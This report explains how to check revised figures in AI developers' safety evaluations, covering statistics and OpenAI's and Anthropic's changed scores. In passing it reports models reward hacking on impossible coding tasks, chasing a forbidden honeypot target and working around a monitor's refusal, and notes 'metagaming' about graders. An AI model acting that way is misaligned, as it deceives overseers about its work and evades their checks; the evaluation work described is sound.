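# Checking the numbers in revised AI safety evaluation reports

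## What a reader needs in order to check a revised number

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. These tests, called evaluations, cover what a model can do, such as writing software or breaking into a computer network, and how it behaves, such as how often it helps with a request it should refuse. Developers use the figures to support safety claims, such as that a new model fails less often than the last one or that it still falls short of some dangerous capability.

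Figures in AI safety evaluation reports change or disappear as developers correct mistakes, retest older models with newer tools, redefine measures, and leave results out of later documents. An edition is a dated public version of a document, and any later change makes a new edition. A superseded figure is a published number that a later edition has replaced or dropped.

Most of these numbers reach the public in documents written by the developer. A system card accompanies a model's release and reports its capability and safety tests. A launch post announces the model on the developer's website, usually with a few headline scores. A risk report, published periodically, gives the developer's argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for such risks, a risk report must reflect the company's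 reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the dangers. Anthropic publishes these reports with redactions, meaning text or data that it withholds from the public edition but keeps in a fuller one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, notes that the reports are due every three to six months and overlap with system cards, but go further by assessing overall risk. Anthropic also condenses each system card into a summary table on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The same result can therefore appear in several places, and a developer can update one and forget the others.

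People base decisions on these reports. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a capability threshold called AI R&D-4. Crossing it would have required the company to write a formal case on the risks of a model pursuing misaligned goals, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. In the announcement, it referred to the system cards of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, where it had conceded that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Outside the companies, the US standards agency NIST counts procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 call for comments on a draft guide, NIST also admitted that consistent practices for making evaluations reproducible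 were only beginning to emerge.

### The parts of a score

A result such as "the model failed 6% of the time" depends on the model snapshot, the test set version, the harness, the number of attempts, the grader, the sample size and the averaging method. A change to any of these can change the 6%, even if the model's name stays the same.

The snapshot is the exact saved state of the model that was tested. If the developer trains the model further before release, the score describes a model that customers never use. The same snapshot can also behave differently depending on who runs it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities because they allow shorter inputs or store its weights at lower numerical precision.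 The network wants evaluators to record the provider as well as the model version.

Test sets also change. Harder questions lower a score, and a leak of the questions into training data raises it. The correct answers to some questions change over time, so an answer key that nobody updates will eventually mark a right answer wrong. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a question asking who the current Prime Minister of Canada is.

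The harness is the software, tools and settings through which a model takes a test. A setting that lets the model reason for longer generally improves its results but costs more to run. Safeguards matter at least as much for a safety test, because a model with its filters off may comply with requests that the public version blocks. Tools can also inflate a score. NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other evaluators have found AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) using those tools to cheat.

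The number of attempts per prompt affects the failure rate more than most readers would guess. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 6% of the time on every prompt, independently at each attempt. If the evaluator tries each prompt once, the failure rate is 6%. If the evaluator tries each prompt ten times and counts a failure when any attempt produces a harmful answer, the rate is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Both rates are correct, the first for a casual user and the second for a persistent one.

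A grader, often another language model, then has to decide what counts as a failure. In CAISI's tool for finding cheating (NIST, 2025), three reviewer models read each transcript and rate their confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. The published results count a detection when the average confidence is 5 or more. With the same transcripts, a cut-off of 7 would give the same count or a lower one.

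A reader needs to know how a report averaged its results, because the same counts can give different overall failure rates. Suppose a model fails 3 of 150 prompts about fraud and 9 of 50 about weapons. Pooling all the prompts gives 12 of 200, or 6%, while averaging the two category rates, 2% and 18%, gives 10%. Some evaluators estimate performance with a statistical model. NIST fitted one to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely. To reproduce such an estimate, a reader needs the specification of the statistical model as well as the counts.

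Sample size affects how far a score could differ from the true value by chance (sampling error), but it does not bias the score up or down. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model fails a share p of n independent trials, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For 12 failures in 200 trials, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.3%. Four times as many trials with the same failure rate would halve the interval's width.

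That formula is less reliable when samples are small and failures are rare, as they often are in safety tests. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. With no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if 200 clean trials proved that the model never fails. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, an alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. For 0 failures in 200 trials, the Wilson interval reaches up to about 1.9%. A reader may need to know which method a report used, because the methods give different intervals. For a score of 83 out of 100, ISED gives an interval of 74% to 89%, which matches Wilson, while the simple formula gives 76% to 90%.

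### Trace, recompute, rerun

An outsider can check a published number at three depths.

Tracing a number means finding the edition and the base figures on which a claim rested. A base figure is a count, score or baseline used to compute the claim, such as 12 failures in 200 trials. Readers can trace a number only if old editions stay available, and they can do it much faster with a changelog, a dated list of what the developer changed. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and describes results scattered across documents or behind outdated links, which leaves readers to piece the evidence together.

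To recompute a published number, a reader needs its base figures, such as counts, and the formula. For example, one table in Miller's paper gives two fictional models scores of 83.6% and 87.7% and a difference of 3.1 points, but those scores differ by 4.1 points. The next table gives the second score as 86.7%, which fits the 3.1-point difference, so the error was in the first table's score. A reader would need both scores to notice the discrepancy, and the second table to tell which number was wrong.

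To rerun a test and compare the result, a reader needs the questions, the harness, the grader, access to the model snapshot and money for computing. The International Network tells evaluators to number test versions and to keep the exact version of the code and full logs of the model's answers and the grader's verdicts. Evaluators may keep these records without publishing them, and some of the material cannot safely be published. ISED advises evaluators to withhold test questions that explain how to make weapons, and to hold back part of other test sets so that developers do not train on them. Published records contain little detail even where these risks do not apply. For 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that developers' own reports filled in none of the basic fields for reproducing a result, compared with 16.6% for third parties.

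A rerun will rarely return the identical number. Models vary their answers from run to run, and some variation persists even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how providers batch requests. A reader therefore needs an interval to judge whether the rerun agrees with the reported number. Passing one kind of check also doesn't mean the number would pass another. A total can match when recomputed from the recorded grades even if the grader misread half the transcripts.

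### Four kinds of revision

What a check has to establish depends on why the number changed, and developers change numbers for quite different reasons.

Correcting an error means that the old number was wrong even under the original method. For example, somebody may have mistyped a score, or a bug in the grader may have counted refusals as failures. The reader needs to know what the error was and whether it affected other results.

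Measuring again means running a test a second time, perhaps with a better harness or more trials. The old number may have been a good measurement under the old conditions. If the developer reruns the test on only one of two models, any comparison between them now compares results from different set-ups.

Redefining changes the measure or the threshold a developer compares it with. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, tied one threshold to AI compressing two years of past progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, in April, specified the first meaning, and Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the substance. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A redefinition can matter even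 when no test result changes. The finding on Opus 4.6 dates from 10 February 2026, when version 2.2 was in force, and Anthropic rewrote the whole policy two weeks later. Anyone who checks that finding against the current wording is checking a different claim. The old wording is easy to find because Anthropic keeps earlier versions online, with marked-up comparisons for several of them.

A revised report may remove a figure without replacing it. There may be a good reason, such as a leaked test set or a hazardous detail, or the figure may have been embarrassing. A reader who has only the later edition cannot tell which, and usually cannot tell that anything is missing.

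### A hypothetical example: 200 trials

In an invented example, a developer runs 200 trials of a safety test on an old model and 200 on a new one. The old model fails 24 and the new one fails 12, so the developer reports in the system card that it has halved failures. Some months later, the developer publishes a new edition of the card after rerunning the old model, which now fails 18 of 200 trials. The new model's result is unchanged.

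Miller uses the same formula as Bowyer and colleagues for the standard error of the difference between two separate samples, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the first edition, this gives 2.8 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 5.6 points.

| Figures in hand | Old model | New model | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
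| First edition | 24 of 200 (12%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 6 points | 0.4 to 11.6 |
| Later edition | 18 of 200 (9%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 3 points | −2.2 to 8.2 |
| Percentages only, if n were 50 | 12% | 6% | 6 points | −5.2 to 17.2 |
| Percentages only, if n were 2,000 | 12% | 6% | 6 points | 4.2 to 7.8 |

The first edition's results barely support "fewer failures". If the new model had failed 13 times instead of 12, the interval for the difference would have run from −0.2 to 11.2, which includes zero. "Halved" always had weaker support, because by the usual approximation for a ratio, the data fit a reduction of anywhere between 3% and 74%. After the rerun, the observed reduction is a third and the interval for the difference includes zero, so the figures no longer show whether the new model fails less often.

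These intervals assume 200 independent trials. If the developer had instead run each model twenty times on each of ten prompts, the true uncertainty could be much larger. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension test, accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. But comparing the models prompt by prompt is more precise if both faced the same 200 prompts and tended to fail on the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the first interval would narrow to a range from 2 to 10 points. A reader can't calculate this from the totals alone and needs the result on each prompt, or at least the correlation.

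A reader with both editions can trace "halved" to the figure of 24 and recompute every figure in the first two rows. They can also compare the old model's two runs, which differ by 3 points, with an interval of −3 to 9, so chance alone could explain the drop from 24 failures to 18. If the set-up was identical and the prompts were fresh, it is reasonable to pool the two runs. That gives 42 failures in 400 against 12 in 200, a difference of 4.5 points, with an interval from barely above zero to 9. (Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same questions as if they were independent.) Only the developer can say whether the set-up was identical, ideally in a changelog.

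A reader who has only the later edition can still find the current result, which is a fall of a third, from 18 to 12, with no firm evidence of improvement. The word "halved" may well remain in the launch post, but the later edition no longer contains the explanation for it. Next to 18 and 12, the word looks like bad arithmetic or exaggeration, and the reader has no way of learning that it once matched the data.

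Readers can check the least when a report gives percentages without counts. They can confirm that 6 is half of 12, but whether the difference means anything depends on the missing number of trials, as the last two rows of the table show. The revision is also ambiguous without that number. At 200 trials, the old model's change from 12% to 9% could be due to chance. At 2,000 trials, the interval for that change would be 1.1 to 4.9 points. Chance would not explain it well, and the reader would have good reason to ask what had changed in the test.

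## OpenAI: launch figures that changed and older models scored again

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced a new flagship model in a launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The post has 40 rows of test results comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with models from Anthropic and Google. Over the next two days OpenAI changed several of those results and then changed most of them back. It added one footnote about the changes but no changelog.

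Most of what outsiders know about the changes comes from *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, compared the live page with copies in a web archive.

### Two days of changes to the Astra post

OpenAI put the post online shortly after 2 pm Eastern time, took it down, and republished it later that afternoon. It first blamed the removal on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and finally told Fortune that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures. The archive saved the page several times between 2:23 pm and 3:11 pm, always with the same hallucination rate for Astra. In the next copy, from about 5:20 pm, five measures had changed.

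All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test and model | 3 Sept, 2:23 pm | 3 Sept, about 5:20 pm | 4 Sept, evening | 5 Sept | 10 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| ExploitBench (June–August), Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
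| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 57.9 |

The first three columns use Forlini's figures. She doesn't give a time for the HealthBench and coding changes, but she counts five changed measures in the 5:20 pm copy, and these two bring the total to five. She doesn't name the coding test, though her later figure matches the post's Terminal-Bench row. The 10 September column comes from a Chinese edition of the post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That edition also has a change made after Forlini's article. It lists another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, at 90.2% on FrontierMath, up from 87.8% in the English edition five days earlier.

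The hallucination rate matters most for safety. On the first figures, Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's (1 − 4.2/12.2). On the 5:20 pm figures it was 79% lower (1 − 2/9.4), and by the following evening it was 66% lower again. The 5:20 pm revision narrowed the gap from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points, even as the percentage reduction grew, because OpenAI lowered Sol's rate by more points than Astra's. If it had lowered only Astra's rate, the reduction would have been 84%.

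In the text of the post, OpenAI also claims that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities in one evaluation. If that is the same test, the claim fits 4.2% and 12.2% (a ratio of 2.9), not 2% and 9.4% (a ratio of 4.7).

Whether chance could explain the changes depends on the number of test items, which OpenAI left out of the system card. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini about this omission and said the card contains barely any details about the hallucination test. By the usual formula for two separate samples of equal size, a fall from 4.2% to 2% is too large to attribute to chance only if the test has at least about 475 items. For Sol's fall from 12.2% to 9.4%, the threshold is about 940 items. Both thresholds would be lower if OpenAI used the same items each time and the model tended to fail on the same ones. Both rates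 later returned to exactly their first values, so OpenAI probably restored the old results rather than running the test a third time.

### OpenAI's explanations

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the snapshot, the harness and the particular run. The spokesperson added that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. This explanation is plausible in general, but it doesn't identify what changed in any of the five cases. Noise of that size also matters more for some tests than for others, since two points is almost half of a 4.2% failure rate but a small fraction of an 88% score.

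ExploitBench is the only case with a specific explanation, and OpenAI has given two that are hard to reconcile. In the June–August version of the test, which OpenAI built itself, a model has to turn 20 recently discovered flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI told Fortune that it was looking into restoring Sol's original score of 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. By 5 September the table showed 5.5% again, but in a new note OpenAI called that figure an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit. According to the note, customers who run Sol at its maximum setting have no such limit, and the model had scored 11.5% with fewer limits "at similar settings". The first explanation implies that 11.5% overstates the performance customers get, while the note implies that 5.5% understates it. Astra scored 39%, which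 is about seven times Sol's score if 5.5% is used and a little over three times if 11.5% is used.

The note allows a partial check of the scores. With one attempt at each of the 20 flaws, a model could score 5% or 10% but not 5.5%. If every flaw got the same number of attempts, the smallest number that fits all three scores is ten, which would make them 11, 23 and 78 successes out of 200. If there were ten attempts per flaw, Sol's score changed by 12 successes, possibly on just two of the flaws.

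The same arithmetic works for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The post doesn't give the number of problems in Tier 4 of version 2, a corrected edition of the test, but the scores in the table, including those OpenAI later replaced, correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41, as long as 83.0% is a rounded 82.9%. On that count, Fable 5.1's score went from 36 problems to 32, then to 34 and back to 36, while Sol's fell by one problem and later recovered. Forlini reports that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards. OpenAI may have switched between leaderboard entries with different settings, but the post doesn't give a source for this row.

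OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions. According to a footnote, GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and Opus 5 answered when Anthropic's safeguards made Fable 5.1 refuse. That substitution might explain why Fable 5.1's score rose by 1.5 points, but not why Opus 5's rose by 1.9.

Some of the 5:20 pm changes made Astra look better, especially its own lower hallucination rate and Fable 5.1's lower mathematics score. Others made it look worse, because Sol's better results on hallucination and ExploitBench made Astra less of an advance, and the HealthBench changes raised a competitor's scores. Of the changes in the table, only the HealthBench ones and 0.2 points on Terminal-Bench were still in place on 5 September. This looks more like several teams sending in late results than a deliberate attempt to favor Astra, and Forlini reports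 that separate research teams calculate the metrics and pass them to a central team for publication. But many people who opened the post once it loaded would have seen the 79% reduction, and OpenAI never told them that it had withdrawn those figures.

Reuel and Hardy raised a different worry, "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions until the score is as high as possible. They pointed out that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did it here, but the post carries a disclaimer that scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the settings for how long a model reasons. Picking the best of several noisy results raises the score even when the settings make no difference. If a model had the same true ability at four effort levels and each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest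 of the four would exceed the true value by about 1.5 points on average.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less troubled. He told Forlini that the updates didn't surprise him, because snapshots, settings and graders are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He would still like companies to report what changed in the assessment when they revise a score. His account fits changes made before a launch, such as Astra's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which was 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists and 99.9% in the post. It fits less well with figures that OpenAI published, then replaced, and restored a day later.

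### Comparing the post with the system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the post, does have a changelog, with entries from 9 to 29 September. On 22 September the company revised Astra's HealthBench results to correct a misconfiguration. It noted the change in the changelog and beside the table, but didn't describe the misconfiguration or give the old values. Astra's score on HealthBench Professional is now 64.7. The launch post had 63.4 on 10 September, presumably the uncorrected value. If so, the correction increased Astra's lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

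Readers can recompute the new score from figures in the card. Long answers tend to score better on this test, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's raw score was 68.2 and its average answer was 3,185 characters long, so the penalty is 3.5 points and the adjusted score is 64.7. Readers can't check the superseded score from the card, because the card no longer includes it.

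On 9 September OpenAI removed a chart comparing measures of "metagaming", its term for a model reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor it. OpenAI wrote in the changelog that it did this to reduce confusion. Later readers can tell from the changelog that a chart is missing, but not what it showed.

Some figures differ between the card and the post with no sign of a revision. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier, forbidden target (a honeypot) in the surrounding test equipment. The post reports that Sol pursued the forbidden target 48.2% of the time, while the card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. Astra's rate is zero in both. The two documents may report different effort levels, or OpenAI may have rerun the test, but the changelog doesn't mention the number.

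In another test, a monitoring system refuses a model's request and OpenAI records whether the model tries to get round the refusal. The post gives Sol a failure rate of 0.29%. The card reports that Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, and exploited a gap in the monitoring system in 0.3%. The post appears to count only the exploits, the more serious kind of failure, but readers have to guess this from the similarity between 0.29% and 0.3%.

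### Old models, new scores

System cards compare a new model with its predecessors, which OpenAI often tests again. For years it has included a notice about this. In an early version, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2024) warned that comparison values for models still in service came from the latest versions of those models and might "vary slightly" from the values at launch. OpenAI dates that card to 1 March 2024, although it released both models in April 2025. It repeated the warning in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

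OpenAI expanded the notice in August 2026, when it updated Sol and a smaller model, Luna, and published a card for them, *GPT-5.6* (2026). The new notice adds that OpenAI's policies, graders, datasets and other measurement details change over time, and that readers generally shouldn't compare the new results with scores from past cards. The Astra card has the same warning. It also says that comparison values "may reflect later versions" of the older models, which leaves open whether they do.

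An older model's score can change because OpenAI updated the model, the test, or both. The results for o3 and o4-mini show how large the change can be. SimpleQA has about four thousand short factual questions, and a model's hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly. StrongReject tests whether known tricks can get a model to produce harmful content.

| Test and measure | Model | o3 and o4-mini card (April 2025) | GPT-5 card (August 2025) |
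|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct answers | o3 | 49% | 54% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | o3 | 51% | 46% |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | o4-mini | 20% | 24% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | o4-mini | 79% | 75% |
| StrongReject, safe responses | o3 | 97% | 98.5% to 99.5% in four categories |

The number of SimpleQA questions is public, so a reader can rule out chance as the cause of o3's change. With four thousand questions in each run, the 95% margin for the change is about 2.2 points, and o3's share of correct answers rose by 5 points. In both cards, its right and wrong answers add up to 100%, so o3 did not start declining questions it might get wrong. OpenAI may have updated the model, the grader or the settings, but the later card's SimpleQA results don't show which. The StrongReject rows are harder to compare because OpenAI replaced a single score with four. All four are above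 the old score, so any average of them would be too.

Rerunning the old model makes the comparison with the new one fairer, because both take the same test under the same grader. In this case it also made OpenAI's new model look less impressive, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't only seeking a flattering comparison. GPT-5's main reasoning model had a hallucination rate of 40% on SimpleQA. The reduction would have been more than a fifth from o3's original 51%, but it was 13% from the rerun figure of 46%, and OpenAI called the improvement slight.

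Readers lose the ability to follow progress across several generations of models. Suppose somebody wants to know how much better GPT-5's reasoning model is on SimpleQA than o1, the model before o3. In the April 2025 card, o3 beat o1 by 2 points, 49% to 47%. In the August card, GPT-5 beat o3 by 1 point, 55% to 54%. Adding the two gains gives 3 points, but subtracting o1's published score from GPT-5's gives 8. If o3 scored higher in August because OpenAI had improved the model, 8 is right. If the test had become easier or the grading more lenient, the answer is nearer 3, since o1 would have scored higher too. Rerunning the April snapshot of o3 with the August test would show which explanation is right, but only OpenAI could be sure of having both.

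Model names also make the scores harder to check, because two versions are called GPT-5.6 Sol. The August version replaced an older model in ChatGPT, while the July version stayed in OpenAI's coding and office products. On HealthBench Professional, the August card lists 54.0 for the August version. The Astra card, published a month later, lists 60.5 for "gpt-5.6-sol" without specifying the month. The second score probably belongs to the July version, which OpenAI calls Sol in the Astra launch post, so the 6.5-point difference probably doesn't mean that Sol improved between the two cards. OpenAI avoided this problem in one table of the August card by listing both versions side by side. On refusing the most dangerous biology requests, the July version scored 0.943 and the August version 0.954.

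The August card also has a table that readers can check, which lists pass or fail results for each scenario in OpenAI's simulated network attacks. Sol passed 10 of the 12 scenarios with a result, which gives the published 83.3%. GPT-5.5 passed 12 of 13, or 92.3%. The table marks Sol's missing scenario as "n/a", so readers can calculate that including it would give Sol 76.9% or 84.6%, both below GPT-5.5's score. However, a pass means at least one success in 16 trials, and the card doesn't show the number of successes. A model with a 10% chance of success on each trial would pass a scenario about 81% of the time.

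### Saturated tests

OpenAI also retires tests, usually because they are saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described its standard test of requests for forbidden content as "relatively saturated" and said it would soon stop publishing the results and use a harder set instead. In the April 2025 card, o3 had already scored at least 98% in every category of forbidden content, and o4-mini's one low score, 93% on extremist propaganda, came from two failures in 30 prompts.

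The harder set, Production Benchmarks, uses conversations modelled on difficult real ones. In August 2026 OpenAI checked whether the model's output broke OpenAI's policies. In September it began checking the model's actions too, and renamed the measure from "not_unsafe" to "safe completion rate". Checking actions is sensible for models that can act through tools, but the change is another reason not to compare the two cards, which were published four weeks apart.

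The Astra card drops two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. OpenAI wrote that recent models had saturated both tests, although in August it had reported results for Sol and Luna on what appear to be the same ones. It now relies on attacks generated by another AI model. The average rate of successful defence against these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. OpenAI already describes a related test, with a score of 99.99%, as saturated, so it may drop that test too.

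A saturated test can still show that a model has got worse, even if a rise from 99.6% to 99.7% is uninformative. Dropping such tests saves effort and keeps a card readable, but without the two old injection tests, readers have to trust that Astra resists the older attacks as well as Sol did. OpenAI could have shown whether it does by running both tests once more and adding one line of results.

OpenAI has also skipped tests for reasons a reader can assess. For the August update, it didn't run one of three tests of whether a model can help design new biological threats. The updated models had scored below the danger threshold on the other two, so under the company's majority rule the third couldn't change the verdict. OpenAI published the July version's score on the skipped test, which was 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600. It also skipped the tests of AI self-improvement, reasoning that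 Sol had similar abilities to the July release on several evaluations of intelligence. This argument is weaker because the card gives no figures for those evaluations.

### Web archives and change trackers

If a developer overwrites a figure, readers depend on somebody else having saved the old page. A web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine uses a program to fetch a page, then stores a copy and records the time. Anyone can also ask it to save a page immediately. Without the 5:20 pm copy, nobody outside OpenAI could easily show that the page had included the 2% figure.

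Each archived copy shows the page at a single moment. The archive Forlini used has no copies from between 3:11 pm and about 5:20 pm on launch day, so she couldn't establish exactly when OpenAI changed the numbers or whether there were other versions in between. Archives also store a page's images and scripts separately from its text, so an archived page can combine parts saved on different dates. Charts are particularly at risk, and OpenAI uses one for some of Astra's results, including how often it makes factual errors in conversations where users had caught earlier models making mistakes.

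Different language editions of a page can also disagree. The introduction to the Filipino edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99%. The English introduction gives 99.9%, as do the tables in both editions. An archived copy in one language is therefore weak evidence for what the page contained in another. Figures copied by third parties are weaker evidence still. A blog post by Vellum, a company that sells AI tools, cites OpenAI's table for a Fable 5.1 score of 70% on the main ExploitBench test. In the table as it stood on 5 September, 70% is Opus 5's score. Vellum may have misread the column or copied an edition that nobody archived.

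Change trackers automate the comparison. A tracker downloads a page at intervals and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the text does. When the hash differs from the last one, the software compares the two texts sentence by sentence and logs the differences. Some services also summarize the change and rate how much it matters. Publishing the hash lets others confirm that a saved copy matches what the tracker downloaded, but the hash doesn't show whether a change was important.

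The tracker ConductAtlas (2026) logged a revision of the GPT-5 system card on 5 September 2026. The only change was in the "Keep reading" list at the bottom of the page, where a link to OpenAI's new safety overview for Astra replaced an older one. ConductAtlas rated the change as low in severity and noted that it didn't affect the safety assessment, but a simple count of OpenAI's revisions would still include it.

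More seriously, the same log entry gives the document's length as 14 sentences, but the GPT-5 system card is far longer. The tracker was evidently monitoring a short page that introduces the card instead of the card itself, so OpenAI could have rewritten every table in the card without triggering an alert.

Reformatting can hide a real change. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) recorded 251 modified sentences on 14 July. Most of the differences were in spacing, punctuation and page numbering, but they also included a new changelog with an entry about a web-browsing test. The entry was dated 10 July, so the tracker's "effective date" of 14 July was only the date it detected the change. It had last captured the document on 8 July.

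Checking at fixed intervals can even make a change appear reversed in the record. ConductAtlas made the captures in both of these entries just after midnight UTC, or shortly after 8 pm Eastern time in summer. A tracker that visited the Astra post every night at that hour would have missed the first 4.2%. It would probably have saved the 2% on 3 September and the 4.2% on 4 September. Its log would then have shown Astra's hallucination rate rising from 2% to 4.2% overnight, when OpenAI had only restored the original figure.

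## Anthropic: the changelogs of its system cards

Anthropic puts a dated changelog near the front of each system card it revises. This gives readers an easier start than Forlini, who needed a web archive to find out what OpenAI had changed in the Astra launch post. The changelogs of five cards, published between May 2025 and June 2026, list changes ranging from corrected scores and a reworded commitment to a semicolon replaced with a comma. Some entries contain enough detail to check, but others make sense only when read alongside the older edition.

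### Cheating rates in the Opus 4 card

One of the largest corrections is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It concerns reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get credit for a task without doing the work. In a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks, Anthropic gave its models programming jobs that it had secretly made unsolvable, for instance by planting a bug in one of the checks the code had to pass. The honest response is to report the problem, but a model might cheat by writing code that detects the broken check and returns whatever answer will pass.

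Anthropic ran the tasks with minimal instructions, and again with instructions to write a general solution and report any faulty checks. An automated grader flagged the cheating. The table shows each model's cheating rate as reported in the card's original edition and in the edition of 2 September 2025.

| Model | Minimal instructions, May | Minimal instructions, September | Anti-cheating prompt, May | Anti-cheating prompt, September |
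|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 47% | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 51% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 78% | 80% | 80% |

According to the corrected figures, Opus 4 cheated on nearly one in five impossible tasks even when asked not to. From the old figures, it seemed that users could almost stop the cheating by asking.

Anthropic explains the changes in footnote 29. It describes the increases in the runs with minimal instructions as minor and attributes them to a larger sample, but doesn't give the sample sizes or the old rates. Chance could explain Sonnet 4's rise from 45% to 51% if the two samples were independent and equally large, with fewer than about 530 runs each. Anthropic does give the old rates for the runs with the anti-cheating prompt. It says it found an error in the number for Opus 4 but doesn't describe it. Sonnet 4's fall from 10% to 7% could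 come from the same error or from the larger sample.

The corrected numbers had been public for four weeks by then, in Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of Opus 4. Anthropic copied the addendum's footnote into the card almost word for word, so the card now refers to "the previous Claude 4 system card" as if it were a different document. Opus 4.1 cheated on 18% of the tasks when given the anti-cheating prompt, more than three times the superseded 5% for Opus 4. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the error, but it may have done so by looking into that apparent increase.

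Anthropic corrected the table in the card but not its caption, which still describes Opus 4 as having the best result under the anti-cheating prompt and as possibly more steerable than Sonnet 4. According to the caption, the prompt reduced cheating by a factor of over 9 for Opus 4 and 4.5 for Sonnet 4. Those factors match the May figures (47/5 = 9.4 and 45/10 = 4.5). The September figures give 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4, so Sonnet 4 is the more steerable model on this test. Anthropic's other conclusion, that both models improved greatly on Sonnet 3.7, still holds.

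A summary figure depends on the same numbers. In the May edition, Anthropic reported that reward hacking had fallen by an average of 67% from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and by 69% from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. Averaging each model's six cheating rates in the card's table and comparing the averages gives reductions close to these, 67.8% and 69.6%. With the September figures, the same calculation gives 61.5% for Opus 4 and 68.6% for Sonnet 4, so the gap between the two models grows from about 2 percentage points to about 7. Anthropic probably calculates the average this way, because the method also gives Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 the same average rate (18.2%), as the addendum says they have.

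In the addendum, Anthropic drew the new conclusion that both Opus models were somewhat worse than Sonnet 4. It slightly overstated the result by describing Sonnet 4 as the least prone to cheating in every category. In one of the two training environments in the table, Opus 4.1 cheated 10% of the time and Sonnet 4 cheated 13% of the time.

### A biology error missing from the changelog

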